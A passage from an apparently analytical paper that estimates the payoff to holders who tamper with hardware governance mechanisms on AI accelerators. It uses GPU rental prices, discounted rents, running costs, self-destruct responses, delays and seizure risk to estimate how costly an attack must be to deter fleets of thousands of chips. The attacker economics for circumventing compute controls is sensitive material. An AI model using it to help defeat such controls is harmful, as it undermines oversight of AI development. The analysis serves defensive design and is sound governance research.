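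| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | H100 | "Implied" price | 2.95 | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | H200 | "Implied" price | 6.88 | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | "Implied" price | 9.52 | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | B300 | "Implied" price | 10.85 | EconoTimes |

The four November figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The article does not name the index or explain what "implied" means. In finance, an implied price is usually calculated from another figure, such as a futures price or the total value of a deal, so the $9.52 may not be a rate any customer paid.

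A later article, EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026), slightly narrows the possible sources of the November figures. It calls them a "weekly implied-price benchmark" and distinguishes them from a set of monthly spot and contract measures whose description matches Silicon Data's. Ornn is a possible source, but it is unclear whether its prices fit. If Ornn's B200 price began the year near its early-March level of $2.31, a 120% increase would have brought it to about $5.10 in October, and it would have had to rise another 87% to reach $9.52 by late November. The starting price could have been higher, which would make the remaining rise smaller.

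A rate of that size is conceivable for a Blackwell chip. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. But until someone identifies the benchmark, $9.52 is a poor basis for a payoff estimate. The ratios between the four chips' rates are somewhat more useful than the rates themselves, provided whoever compiled the figures treated all four chips the same way.

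The SpaceX cut is one of several signs that the shortage may be easing. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has handed back chips. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some start-ups rented too much. But on the implied measure, only the B300 became cheaper in the week to 28 November, falling 5.7%, while the H200 rose 14.7%. Silicon Data's comparison of November with May does not show whether prices have started to fall, because a price that has recently dropped can still be well above its May level.

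Silicon Data's contract rates give some information about the future. Between May and November the B200's spot price rose 28%, its one-year rate 22% and its two-year rate only 14%. Suppose the one-year and two-year rates were equal in May, and call that rate 100. By November they were 122 and 114. Ignoring interest, the two-year contract then implies a rate for the second year of

2 × 114 − 122 = 106.

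On that assumption, the first year's price rose by 22% and the second year's by only 6%. Buyers and sellers therefore expected most of the increase to be temporary, unless sellers had begun to offer larger discounts for long commitments.

*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2027 and counts $1.3 trillion of leases signed so far in 2026. It warns that the shortage could move to chips, in which case the new data centres would do less to lower chip rental rates.

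### The price of computation

Customers rent a chip for the work it does, so the hourly rate should be divided by the work done in an hour. For running language models, a common unit of work is the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter, puts the B200 at about 12,305 tokens a second and the H100 at about 3,000. At those rates, the B200 processes 44.3 million tokens an hour and the H100 processes 10.8 million, a ratio of 4.1.

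The ratio is rough because the B200 figure is for a model that uses four-bit numbers, which a chip can process faster than longer ones. Work that needs more precise numbers, as training usually does, gains less from the newer chip.

With this ratio, the price of an hour and the price of computation can move in opposite directions. Take a customer who rented an H100 at SemiAnalysis's composite rate of $2.84 in October 2025 and moved to a B200 at $3.68 in April 2026. The hourly rate went up by 30%. The cost of a million tokens fell from about 26 cents to 8 cents, or by 68%, if the customer kept both chips fully busy. (The two composites use different methods, so the true saving may differ a little.)

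Customers who already had a B200 did not get that saving. On Ornn's index, the cost of a million tokens on that chip rose from about 5 cents to 11 cents over six weeks in spring, in step with the hourly rate.

The B200's advantage over the H100 shrank as its rent rose. In Ornn's data to October, the B200's price rose 2.20-fold and the H100's rose 1.35-fold, so computation on a B200 became 63% more expensive relative to computation on an H100. The 63% figure does not depend on how much faster the B200 is, as long as neither chip's speed changed.

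At the implied prices of 28 November, the B200 cost 3.2 times as much per hour as the H100. With 4.1 times the H100's performance, it still produced tokens for 21% less. A job that runs only 2.3 times as fast on a B200 would have cost 40% more than on an H100. This agrees with SemiAnalysis's observation in the spring that H100s could still offer the best value for training, while large models ran most cheaply on the newest systems.

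The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, which large models need when they serve many users. Renters were paying for that memory in November, when the H200's implied price was 2.3 times the H100's. This made the H200 more than twice as expensive per arithmetic operation, the unit counted by legal thresholds such as the one in the EU's AI Act. An analyst who wants to know what a freed chip adds to a training run should use the price of computation for training, because a price per token would rank the same chips differently.

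### Why the forecasts failed

The first mistaken forecast was too high. Cheah recalls that Nvidia's marketing projected $4 per GPU-hour for four years, but that the market price fell below $4 in less than a year and a half. Investors who bought H100s based on that projection assumed the shortage would last.

In 2025 most forecasters made the opposite error and underestimated later rental prices. SemiAnalysis called rentals a "buyers' market" and expected prices to keep declining in the medium to long term, because newer chips make computation cheaper. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". IntuitionLabs expected on-demand H100 rates to settle at roughly $2 to $3, but when it checked again in October 2026, most of the providers it covered were charging more. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies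 for assuming in their accounts that a GPU would stay useful for six years.

The reasoning behind the 2025 forecasts holds only for customers who can get a B200. If a B200 does 4.1 times the work of an H100 and rents for $3.68, those customers should pay no more than about 90 cents for an H100. In early 2026 providers had no B200s left to rent, so the alternative to an H100 was often no chip at all, and the composite H100 rate stayed near $2.80.

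Forecasters had also assumed that demand was roughly fixed, so each new Blackwell chip would displace several Hoppers. Instead, demand grew faster than the supply of both. The expected price gap between the generations did open later in the year, but mainly because the B200 became more expensive to rent. H100s also rented for more than they had a year before.

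## From an hourly rate to the value of a freed chip

An attacker pays most of the break cost at the start and collects the gain over the years the chip runs. To compare the two, an analyst has to convert the rental rate into a present value. Investors make the same calculation when deciding what to pay for a machine they intend to rent out.

### Rent and the price of a machine

In a competitive market, a machine's price is roughly the sum of its future net rents, meaning rents minus running costs. Later rents count for less, because money received in three years is worth less than money received now. If *R*₁ is the net rent in the first year, *R*₂ in the second and so on, *r* is the yearly discount rate and the machine lasts three years, its price is about

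*P* = *R*₁/(1 + *r*) + *R*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *R*₃/(1 + *r*)³.

If machines sold for less than this, investors would buy them to rent out, and the price would rise. If they sold for more, anyone who needed one would rent instead of buying, and the price would fall.

The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson worked in the other direction in the 1960s, from the price of a machine to the rent it has to earn. This required rent is known as the user cost of capital. An owner who keeps a machine worth *P* for a year gives up the return *r* that the money could have earned elsewhere, and the machine loses a share *d* of its value. Leaving out taxes, the year's net rent must cover both:

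*R* = *P* × (*r* + *d*).

At a 10% discount rate, a machine that costs $27,500 and loses a quarter of its value in a year has to earn $9,625 in that year.

Freeing a chip is a way of acquiring a working one, so the link between rent and price applies to tampering. If a governed chip will not run for its holder, the payoff from freeing it is the discounted sum of the net rents it can then earn or save. That sum can be checked against the market price of a working chip.

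### Hours sold and running costs

The net value of a freed chip in one year is

8,760 × (*u* × *p* − *c*),

where *p* is the hourly rent, *u* is the share of hours in which somebody uses the chip, and *c* is the hourly cost of power and hosting. The attacker pays *c* in every hour, including idle ones. (An idle chip draws less power, so this slightly overstates the cost.)

Gross rent overstates the payoff because the holder of a freed chip has to pay the running costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs costs $190,000 a year to operate, or $0.30 per GPU-hour. Electricity accounts for a little over half of that. The estimate leaves out the land, building, electrical systems and cooling equipment, which add about $1.5 million to the rack's $3 million price.

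An analyst can estimate *c* for an H100 by adding the costs of power and maintenance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a chip's power use by 1.3 to 1.5 to allow for cooling and other overheads, and adds 3% of the purchase price each year for maintenance. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives baseline electricity costs of about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site with 500,000 GPUs and 21 cents for a smaller one. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server draw 1.2 kilowatts, and overheads add 30%. Power then costs 22 to 32 cents an hour. Maintenance on a $27,500 chip adds 9 cents, for a total of 31 to 42 cents. A figure of $0.40 is therefore reasonable for a holder that already has a data centre, but too low for one that has to rent space.

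The share of hours used is harder to establish. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* assumes that idle time is small because capacity was scarce, but does not measure it. Zhuang and colleagues use 70% as an example of realistic use. The example below assumes 80%, which allows for breakdowns and gaps between customers.

### A worked example

The H100's one-year contract rate reached its low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Assume a chip freed then would run for three years, with *u* = 0.8 and *c* = $0.40, and that rents would fall 25% a year, close to their average decline over the previous two years. The discount rate is 10%, and each year's money arrives at the end of the year.

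| Year | Rent per hour | Net value per hour | Net value for the year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.700 | $0.960 | $8,410 | $7,645 |
| 2 | $1.275 | $0.620 | $5,431 | $4,489 |
| 3 | $0.956 | $0.365 | $3,197 | $2,402 |
| Total | | | | $14,536 |

The freed chip is worth about $14,500. Multiplying the $1.70 hourly rate by the 26,280 hours in three years would give $44,700, about three times as much. Falling rents account for $10,200 of the difference, idle hours for $6,900, discounting for $4,300 and running costs for $8,700.

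By March 2026 the contract rate had risen to $2.35. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chip is then worth about $23,400 to an attacker. The rent rose by 38% but the chip's value rose by 61%, because running costs stayed the same. At $1.70, the discounted rents come to $23,200, and subtracting $8,700 in running costs leaves $14,500. The higher rate adds $8,900 to the rents and therefore the same amount to the chip's value.

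With these assumptions the value *V* depends on the starting rent in a simple way:

*V* ≈ 13,676 × *p* − 8,714.

Every 10 cents on the hourly rate adds about $1,370 to the value of a chip. A percentage change in the rate changes the chip's value by a larger percentage, and this effect is strongest when rates are low, because running costs then take a larger share of the rate.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

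| Assumption changed | Value at $1.70 | Value at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14,500 | $23,400 |
| Chip in use 60% of the time | $8,700 | $15,400 |
| Chip in use all the time | $20,300 | $31,500 |
| Running costs of $0.60 an hour | $10,200 | $19,100 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $16,200 | $26,200 |
| Discount rate of 20% | $12,600 | $20,300 |
| Rents stay flat for three years | $20,900 | $32,200 |
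| Chip runs until rent no longer covers its costs | $15,700 | $27,100 |

The discount rate matters less than the path of rents or the share of hours used. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* tests rates from 3% to 12% for power projects. An attacker might reasonably use a higher rate, since inspectors may find the freed chips before the chips earn back the cost of the attack.

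Use and rent also tend to rise together, because a shortage of chips pushes both up. If use rose from 70% to 95% as the rent went from $1.70 to $2.35, the value of a freed chip would grow to about two and a half times its original level, from $11,600 to $29,500.

The last row of the table replaces the fixed three-year life, which O'Gara and colleagues also assume for AI accelerators, with one that depends on rent. If rents fall 25% a year, the chip covers its running costs for five years from a starting rent of $1.70 and for six years from $2.35. SemiAnalysis also says that higher rents extend a GPU's economic life in ordinary rental fleets. The extra years add little to the value here because rents have fallen so far by then.

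Real chips have often lasted longer than three years. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that Microsoft retired its cloud machines based on the V100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100, after about seven and a half years. The A100, released in 2020, was still renting for $1.64 an hour on 21 November 2026, according to the GPU prices listed with Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. If H100 rents stayed at $1.70 for six years, a freed chip would be worth $36,600, two and a half times the figure in the worked example.

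### Checking the result against purchase prices

Barkr, a company that values GPUs for lenders, reported in April 2026 that used H100s were selling for $25,000 to $30,000, down from more than $40,000 in late 2023. At the March rent of $2.35 and a three-year life, the formula gives $23,400 if rents fall 25% a year and $32,200 if they stay flat. Those resale prices fit a three-year life with rents falling 6% to 20% a year, but they also fit a six-year life with rents falling 25% a year. Six years of flat rents at $2.35 would make the chip worth $56,500, so buyers in the spring of 2026 were evidently not counting on that.

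The user-cost formula allows the same check in reverse. If a $27,500 chip loses a quarter of its value in a year, it has to earn $9,625 that year, plus $3,504 to cover running costs. At 80% use, that requires a rent of $1.87 an hour. The actual contract rate was higher, which suggests that buyers expected the chip to lose about 37% of its value over the following year. Part of the gap may simply be because the rent also has to pay for the server and network around the chip.

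Resale prices are not precise enough to settle the matter. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by Harrison of HOBI, a company that resells retired hardware, cites reports of $15,000 to $20,000 for H100-class units. Location may explain some of the difference. According to Barkr, a server in a data centre with secure power is worth much more than the same server in a warehouse.

The estimates are further apart for older chips. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which reports on running language models on very old GPUs, found second-hand A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory at $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below their launch price. Barkr puts A100s at $10,000 to $15,000, without giving the memory size. At Silicon Data's November rent, 80% use and running costs of $0.40 an hour, an A100 would earn about $8,000 a year. A chip that could earn this much should not sell for $1,900, so the cheap ones may lack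 the servers and power they need to earn that rent. An analyst who adds a resale value at the end of a freed chip's life therefore has to choose between very different figures.

Barkr argues that rents and resale prices have diverged. Its resale price index, which adjusts for the mix of models sold, rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026, while H100 rents fell 60% to 70% from their peak. But that peak was the shortage rate of about $8 an hour, some months before the resale index begins. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rate was about $2.35 in the second quarter of 2024 and again in March 2026. In between, the contract rate fell to $1.70 while the resale index stayed above 105. The theory predicts this divergence if buyers thought the low rents were temporary, because a chip's price depends on all its future rents. Barkr also has a commercial interest in showing lenders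 that GPUs hold their value.

In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Mihir Kshirsagar drew the opposite conclusion from low rents. He argued that H100 and A100 rents had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin, citing an H100 rate of $2.10 an hour on 17 December 2025. At that rate, a chip rented 80% of the time earns an average of $1.68 an hour, more than four times the running costs estimated above. His description fits only if operating costs include much of the hardware's purchase price. By 21 November 2026, Silicon Data's H100 rate was $3.10.

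Purchase prices are most useful for catching a rent that is too high. CoreWeave's list price for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs was $756 an hour in October 2025, or $10.50 per GPU. At that rate, the formula gives a value of $135,000 per GPU. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the whole installation, including the building, cost about $62,500 per GPU. If investors could earn twice their money after costs, they would build more data centres and rents would fall. Either the shortage of chips and power was stopping them, or few customers paid the list price for years at a time.

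An attacker who can buy an equivalent unrestricted chip has no reason to spend more than its price on freeing a governed one. If the rent formula gives a figure above that price, the price is the better estimate of the payoff from tampering, provided the attacker can buy the unrestricted chip.

### How many chips make an attack pay

The value per chip can now go into the earlier comparison with the break cost, adjusted for attempts that fail. If *F* is again the fixed cost, *k* (called *c* earlier) is the cost of each attempt on a chip and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the attack makes money for a holder of more than

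*N* = *F* / (*sV* − *k*)

chips. Take an invented attack with *F* = $50 million, *k* = $2,000 and *s* = 0.9. At a rent of $1.70 an attempt is worth $13,100 on average and costs $2,000, which leaves $11,100, and the attacker needs about 4,500 chips. At $2.35 it needs about 2,600. Nothing about the chip or the attack has changed between October and March, yet holders with 2,600 to 4,500 chips now have a reason to attack.

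*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for licensing chips, aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more of them. A fixed cost of $50 million is too low to achieve this at either rent. The fixed cost would have to be at least $111 million to stop a holder of 10,000 chips at a rent of $1.70 an hour, and at least $191 million at $2.35. The 38% rise in rent has therefore raised the required fixed cost by 72%.

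The fixed cost soon becomes impractical as a defence as fleets grow. At $2.35 an hour, a holder of 100,000 chips would find the attack worthwhile unless it cost $1.9 billion to develop. The cost per attempt, *k*, protects better because it recurs for every chip attacked. If *k* exceeds $21,100, the attack is unprofitable at $2.35 for a fleet of any size. This agrees with Ansari's judgement that physical attacks on individual chips do not scale to thousands of them, even for governments.

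The fixed cost to an attacker may also be lower than *F*, since the first attacker can sell its method to others. If it has many customers, each may pay only a small fraction of *F*. *N* is then the number of chips held by everyone who might share the expense.

Part of *F* is the cost of the chips that the attacker uses up while learning how to defeat the mechanism. Anagnostopoulos notes in *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay from 2013–14, that attacks on hardware often need many identical chips. He was writing about smart cards, whose chips cost about 60 euro cents each to make by his calculation, so using up 200 of them costs €120. At $27,500 each, 200 H100s cost $5.5 million, or 11% of the fixed cost in the example.

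### Chips lost in failed attempts

Designers can make a failed attempt to tamper more expensive by having the chip destroy itself or erase a key it needs to start. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several such responses.

The attacker then risks whatever the chip was worth to it under the rule. The calculation so far has taken that to be nothing, but suppose it is *L*. A successful attempt gains *V* − *L*, and a failed attempt loses *L*. The average gain per attempt, after its cost, is

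*s* × (*V* − *L*) − (1 − *s*) × *L* − *k*.

The middle term is the expected loss from destroyed chips, which is zero if failed attempts leave the chips unharmed. The table shows how many chips the attacker needs when *L* is $5,000 and the other costs are unchanged.

| Share of attempts that succeed | What happens to the other chips | Chips needed at $1.70 | Chips needed at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
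| 90% | Unharmed | 7,600 | 3,400 |
| 90% | Destroyed | 8,200 | 3,600 |
| 50% | Unharmed | 18,100 | 6,900 |
| 50% | Destroyed | 187,000 | 10,600 |

Self-destruction adds little protection against a reliable attack, because few chips are lost. Against an attack that fails half the time, it raises the number of chips needed about tenfold at a rent of $1.70, but most of that protection disappears at $2.35. The average gain per attempt at $1.70 is only $268, so a modest increase in the value of a freed chip multiplies that gain many times. A mechanism that seems very secure in such a calculation may therefore be close to the point where the attack becomes profitable.

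False alarms limit how far designers can go. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low false-alarm rate could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth $2.75 million at $27,500 each.

### What a year's delay is worth

A mechanism that only slows the attacker down still reduces the payoff. Suppose the attacker already holds the chips but needs a year to develop the attack, and the chips still reach the end of their lives on the same date. The attacker loses the first year's net rent, which is the largest of the three. The value per chip falls from $14,500 to $6,900 at a starting rent of $1.70, and from $23,400 to $11,600 at $2.35.

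If the original attack costs are all paid at the start and the chips are worth nothing to their holder under the rule, a year's delay raises the number of chips needed to make the attack worthwhile from 4,500 to 11,900 at a rent of $1.70, and from 2,600 to 5,900 at $2.35. That is enough to deter a holder of 10,000 chips at the lower rent but not at the higher one. With a two-year delay, the attacker needs about 309,000 chips at the lower rent and 26,400 at the higher one.

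These results depend on rents falling and chips having a short life. If the rent stayed at $1.70 for six years, a year's delay would cost the attacker only 21% of the value. Forcing attackers to start again with each chip generation, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, also achieves less if the old chips still earn good rents when the attack is ready.

Delay may not reduce the payoff. Suppose an attacker began work when the rent was $1.70 an hour and finished a year later. If the rent had risen to $2.35 by then and fell 25% over the following year, the two remaining years would be worth $17,400, valued as of the time the attacker began. That is more than the $14,500 the attacker could have expected from an immediate attack, assuming falling rents.

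### A margin for later rents

Designers fix most of a chip's protection before it is manufactured, but its rental price keeps changing while the chip is in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that can't be repaired without a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of chips. It puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each.

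On the timetable that Ansari repeats, a mechanism begun at the end of 2026 would not be in widespread use until between mid-2032 and late 2034. Its protection therefore has to be strong enough for the rents of the 2030s, which nobody can forecast reliably. If designers had set the fixed cost at $150 million in October 2025 to stop holders of 10,000 chips, they would have had $39 million to spare at the time but would have been $41 million short by March.

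A security threshold therefore needs a margin above the payoff at current rents. The next table gives a rough idea of the margin's size by applying the formula to changes in rent since 2023, with the assumptions of the worked example.

| Change in rent | Dollars per GPU-hour | Value per chip | Increase in value | Source of rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 to March 2026 | 1.70 to 2.35 | $14,500 to $23,400 | 1.6 times | SemiAnalysis |
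| H100, from the October 2025 low back to the late-2023 level | 1.70 to 2.98 | $14,500 to $32,000 | 2.2 times | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, Ornn index, early March to 7 September 2026 | 2.31 to 6.75 | $22,900 to $83,600 | 3.7 times | Tunguz; 정 |

The September figure for the B200 comes from a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), which also shows that the H100's rate rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in a single month. An increase that lasts a few weeks hardly changes the rental income from a chip over three years, so designers can ignore most monthly movements in such an index.

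The B200's increase needs a similar correction, because contract prices in 2026 suggested that the market expected part of the rise to be temporary. But even if the rent halved every year after September, a B200 freed that month would be worth about $62,700, or 2.7 times the March estimate. These ratios are slightly too low because they use the H100's running costs for the B200, which draws more power.

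For the H100, a margin of slightly more than a factor of two would have covered the full range of one-year contract rates since late 2023. It would not have been enough for a newer chip, and chips with future mechanisms will be new when they go on sale. If designers start from a low rent, they should probably require the attack to cost three to four times the payoff at that rent. This multiple is a judgement based on three years of prices, which included one fall and one rise, and it can't be given a probability.

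Using the same multiple when rental prices peak would be wasteful. In late 2023 the formula would have valued an H100 at $32,000, and tripling that gives $96,000, more than six times what the chip was worth two years later. O'Gara and colleagues point out that protection adds research, testing and hardware costs, and that sealed enclosures make maintenance harder. A steadier method is to calculate the payoff at the highest long-contract rate on record, whatever the current rate is, and add a margin for chips with no price history.

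For the largest fleets, the margin must be added to the cost per attempt rather than to *F*. If rents rise enough to use up the margin after the chips are sold, regulators can still raise the attacker's expected costs without changing the chip, by inspecting more often or increasing penalties.

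## How a freed chip differs from a rented one

Most of the calculations so far assume that an hour on a freed chip is worth as much as an hour rented from a cloud company, and that the chip was worth nothing to its holder before the tampering. Both assumptions tend to inflate the payoff. An hour on a freed chip is usually worth less than a rented hour, and many governed chips would still do useful work under the rule.

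### What freeing the chip adds

*V* is the present value of everything the holder can earn or save with the freed chip. *L* is the present value of the best option the holder has for the same chip while obeying the rule. The added value is *V* − *L*. The best permitted option may be one the holder has not chosen, such as selling the chip to someone whom the rule allows to run it. The rent formula gives *V*, which is about $23,400 for an H100 at the March 2026 contract rate of $2.35 an hour, while *L* depends on what the mechanism does.

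If a chip will not run without a licence and its holder cannot get one, *L* is close to zero and nearly all the net rent is added value. CNAS gives two examples of owners whose chips a regulator might want to stop: those who acquired them in breach of an export-control agreement, and those who refuse legally required verification. A smuggler cannot make its position lawful, so it gains the full $23,400. A company that refuses verification could get its chips running again by agreeing to it, so its added value is only what it is worth to the company to avoid the staff time, delay and exposed secrets that verification would involve.

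A chip that works only in an approved place is worth what it would earn there, minus the cost of moving it. If rents are the same in both places and moving the chip costs $1,000, tampering saves the holder $1,000, however high the rent is. If customs officers would seize the chip on its way back, *L* falls to zero and the holder is in the smuggler's position. This assumes that the chip stops working in the wrong place, as in the system O'Gara and colleagues describe, where regulators could deactivate chips that turn up in export-controlled countries. A tool that only reports a chip's location leaves its computing power unchanged.

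A chip that works fully but reports its use earns the market rent with or without the reports, so *V* and *L* are equal and tampering adds no value measured in rent. The holder may still have a strong reason to tamper. A developer might hide a training run to avoid a safety evaluation, a delay or a ban, and the value of hiding it depends on the regulation and the model. If cloud companies rented out both metered and unmetered chips, the difference in rates would show what some customers pay for secrecy. Nobody can observe that difference yet, because no accelerator with secure metering is on the market.

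### The price of fast connections

A limit on connecting chips is harder to value, because the chip still does small jobs as well as before. A holder that wants a large cluster could rent out its capped chips individually and rent well-connected ones from someone else, paying the difference between the two rates. As long as large clusters are available to rent, removing the cap is worth no more than that difference.

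The cleanest comparison comes from Voltage Park, a neocloud that rents the same H100s with two kinds of network. Its *Long-Term Reserve for Large-Scale Projects* lists them on demand at $2.25 an hour with ordinary Ethernet and $3.00 with InfiniBand, a faster network that suits large training runs. Another undated price list, *World-Class Infrastructure & Hardware*, lists them at $1.99 and $2.49.

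At other sellers, the price difference reflects more than the network. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $3.99 in a server of eight and at $5.54 to $6.16 in a cluster. The clusters are connected by InfiniBand, but they are also managed and have a two-week minimum rental. Microsoft's Azure charges $98.32 an hour for a server of eight H100s, or $12.29 per GPU, according to CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5*. Its single-H100 machine costs $6.98 an hour. Microsoft's *ND H100 v5 series* gives each GPU in the larger server its own InfiniBand link, while Microsoft's *NCads H100 v5-series* lists InfiniBand as unsupported on the single-GPU machine. The two machines also use different versions of the H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU in the larger server and 94 in the single-GPU machine.

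Amazon charges no premium for the H100s in its eight-chip server, which has four times the network capacity per chip of its single-chip machine. CloudOptimo's *p5.48xlarge vs p5.4xlarge* puts the single-chip machine at $6.88 an hour, exactly one-eighth of the price of the larger server. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025) announced the single-chip machine in August 2025, so Boscoe and colleagues are mistaken in reporting that Amazon rents H100s only in servers of eight.

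| Seller and chip | Without fast links between servers | With fast links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park, H100, lower price list | $1.99 | $2.49 | 25% |
| Voltage Park, H100, higher price list | $2.25 | $3.00 | 33% |
| Lambda, H100, server of eight and cluster of 256 | $3.99 | $5.54 | 39% |
| Lambda, B200, server of eight and cluster of 256 | $6.69 | $8.87 | 33% |
| Azure, H100, single GPU and server of eight | $6.98 | $12.29 | 76% |
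| Amazon, H100, single GPU and server of eight | $6.88 | $6.88 | 0% |

At the two neoclouds, a chip without fast links rents for 20% to 28% less than one with them. Suppose a well-connected H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and a poorly connected one for a quarter less. The cap then costs the holder 59 cents an hour, and removing it adds about $8,000 to the chip's value, roughly a third of the $23,400. In the earlier hypothetical $50 million attack, the attacker would need about 9,600 chips instead of 2,600.

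The $8,000 is slightly too high for a holder that would have to buy the switches and cables itself. It could also be far too low, because a regulator might allow clusters of 256 chips and forbid clusters of 10,000, and these prices only compare a fast network with a slow one. Lambda's rate per GPU falls as the cluster grows from 16 chips to 256, probably because larger orders earn a discount. A developer that needs thousands of connected chips would pay extra for them if it had to, but the price list does not show how much.

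The gain also depends on the holder's work. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, treat a rented GPU as a bundle of arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links to other chips. They ran eight language models on a server of eight B200s and found that use of each resource varied by a factor of up to 45, although customers pay the same hourly rate whichever resources they use. Programs that run on one GPU do not use the links, so a holder with only such work gains nothing from removing a cap on them unless it rents the chips to somebody else.

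### Repairs, updates and support

The rent for a chip also buys replacements when hardware fails, technical support, current software and reasonable certainty that using the machine is legal. The holder of a freed chip may have none of these. They can hardly return a faulty chip to the manufacturer if it shows signs of tampering. In CNAS's design, a security module blocks any chip whose firmware (the basic software that controls it) is out of date, so users have to install fixes for known weaknesses. The holder of a freed chip has to refuse those updates, because one of them might fix the weakness used to free the chip, and so misses any other improvements they contain.

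Let *q* be the value of an hour on the freed chip as a share of the market rent. As with a fall in rent, the chip's value falls proportionally faster than *q*. At a market rent of $2.35 an hour, a *q* of 0.9 reduces the chip's value by 14%, from $23,400 to $20,200, and a *q* of 0.7 reduces it by 41%, to $13,800. The discount from market rent should leave out ordinary maintenance, which the running costs of $0.40 an hour already cover.

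Marketplaces for cheaper, less dependable hours give some idea of *q*. RunPod rents out the PCIe version of the H100 from both secure data centres and independent hosts. An older copy of its price page lists the chips in secure data centres at $2.89 an hour with 99.99% reliability, and those from independent hosts at $2.69 with 99%. The independent hosts' chips would be unavailable for about 87 more hours a year, or 1% of the time, but they cost 7% less. By August 2026, according to Spheron's *GPU Cloud Pricing Comparison, Runpod vs Vast.ai*, the independent hosts' rate had dropped to $1.99 while the secure rate was still $2.89, so the discount had grown to 31%.

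Spheron competes with both companies it compares, so its estimates of their hidden costs deserve some suspicion. It calculates that restarts add 20% to 40% to the price of unverified hosts on the marketplace Vast.ai, where H100s rent for $0.90 to $1.87. Adding 40% to the highest rate gives $2.62, which is less than RunPod's secure rate. So customers seem to pay for security and predictability as well as fewer restarts.

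Renters also pay to avoid uncertainty about what they are renting. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports that some RunPod customers start and stop machines repeatedly until they get a good one, because RunPod does not tell them whose hardware they will get. Customers of a reseller with freed chips would know even less, so a *q* of about 0.7 is plausible for that business. A holder that uses the chips itself knows their faults and can plan around them.

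### The chance of losing the chip

Inspectors may find and seize a freed chip, or the manufacturer may find a way to disable it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists tamper-evident and self-destructing hardware for AI accelerators as an open problem, partly because cooling and fast links have to pass through the protective casing. Nobody knows how often inspectors would catch a freed chip, so any calculation has to assume a chance of loss.

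Suppose the holder loses the chip with probability *h* in each year and earns nothing from it in the year of the loss. The probability that the chip is still running after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ are the net rents for the three years and *r* is the discount rate, the value becomes

*V* = *N*₁ × *g* + *N*₂ × *g*² + *N*₃ × *g*³, where *g* = (1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*).

At a starting rent of $2.35, the net rents over the first three years are $12,965, $8,848 and $5,760. With a 10% discount rate and a 20% yearly chance of loss, they are worth $9,400, $4,700 and $2,200 today. The total, $16,300, is 30% less than it would be without the risk of loss. A discount rate of 37.5% with no separate risk of loss would give the same total, so an analyst who has already raised the discount rate to allow for detection should not subtract the risk again.

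If the chip is seized, the holder also loses whatever the chip was worth under the rule. The table combines the two corrections, using the figures above and leaving out the cost of the attack. A negative number means the holder expects to lose more from seizure than it gains in rent.

| What the chip can do under the rule | Value under the rule | Added value with no risk | Added value at 10% a year | Added value at 20% a year |
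|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the holder cannot get a licence | $0 | $23,400 | $19,700 | $16,300 |
| Work in small clusters | $15,400 | $8,000 | $4,300 | $900 |
| Work in another country, after a $1,000 move | $22,400 | $1,000 | −$2,700 | −$6,100 |
| Work fully, but report its use | $23,400 | $0 | −$3,700 | −$7,100 |

Inspections deter tampering much more when the chip is already useful. A 20% yearly chance of losing the chip removes 30% of the smuggler's gain but 88% of the gain from lifting a cap on clusters. At about 23%, the holder gains nothing by lifting the cap.

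For a chip that only reports its use, the rent indicates what the holder risks by tampering, but not how much the holder gains by hiding that use. At a 10% yearly chance of loss, secrecy must be worth more than $3,700 a chip, or $37 million for 10,000 chips, before tampering makes sense. Fines and the cost of the attack raise that figure.

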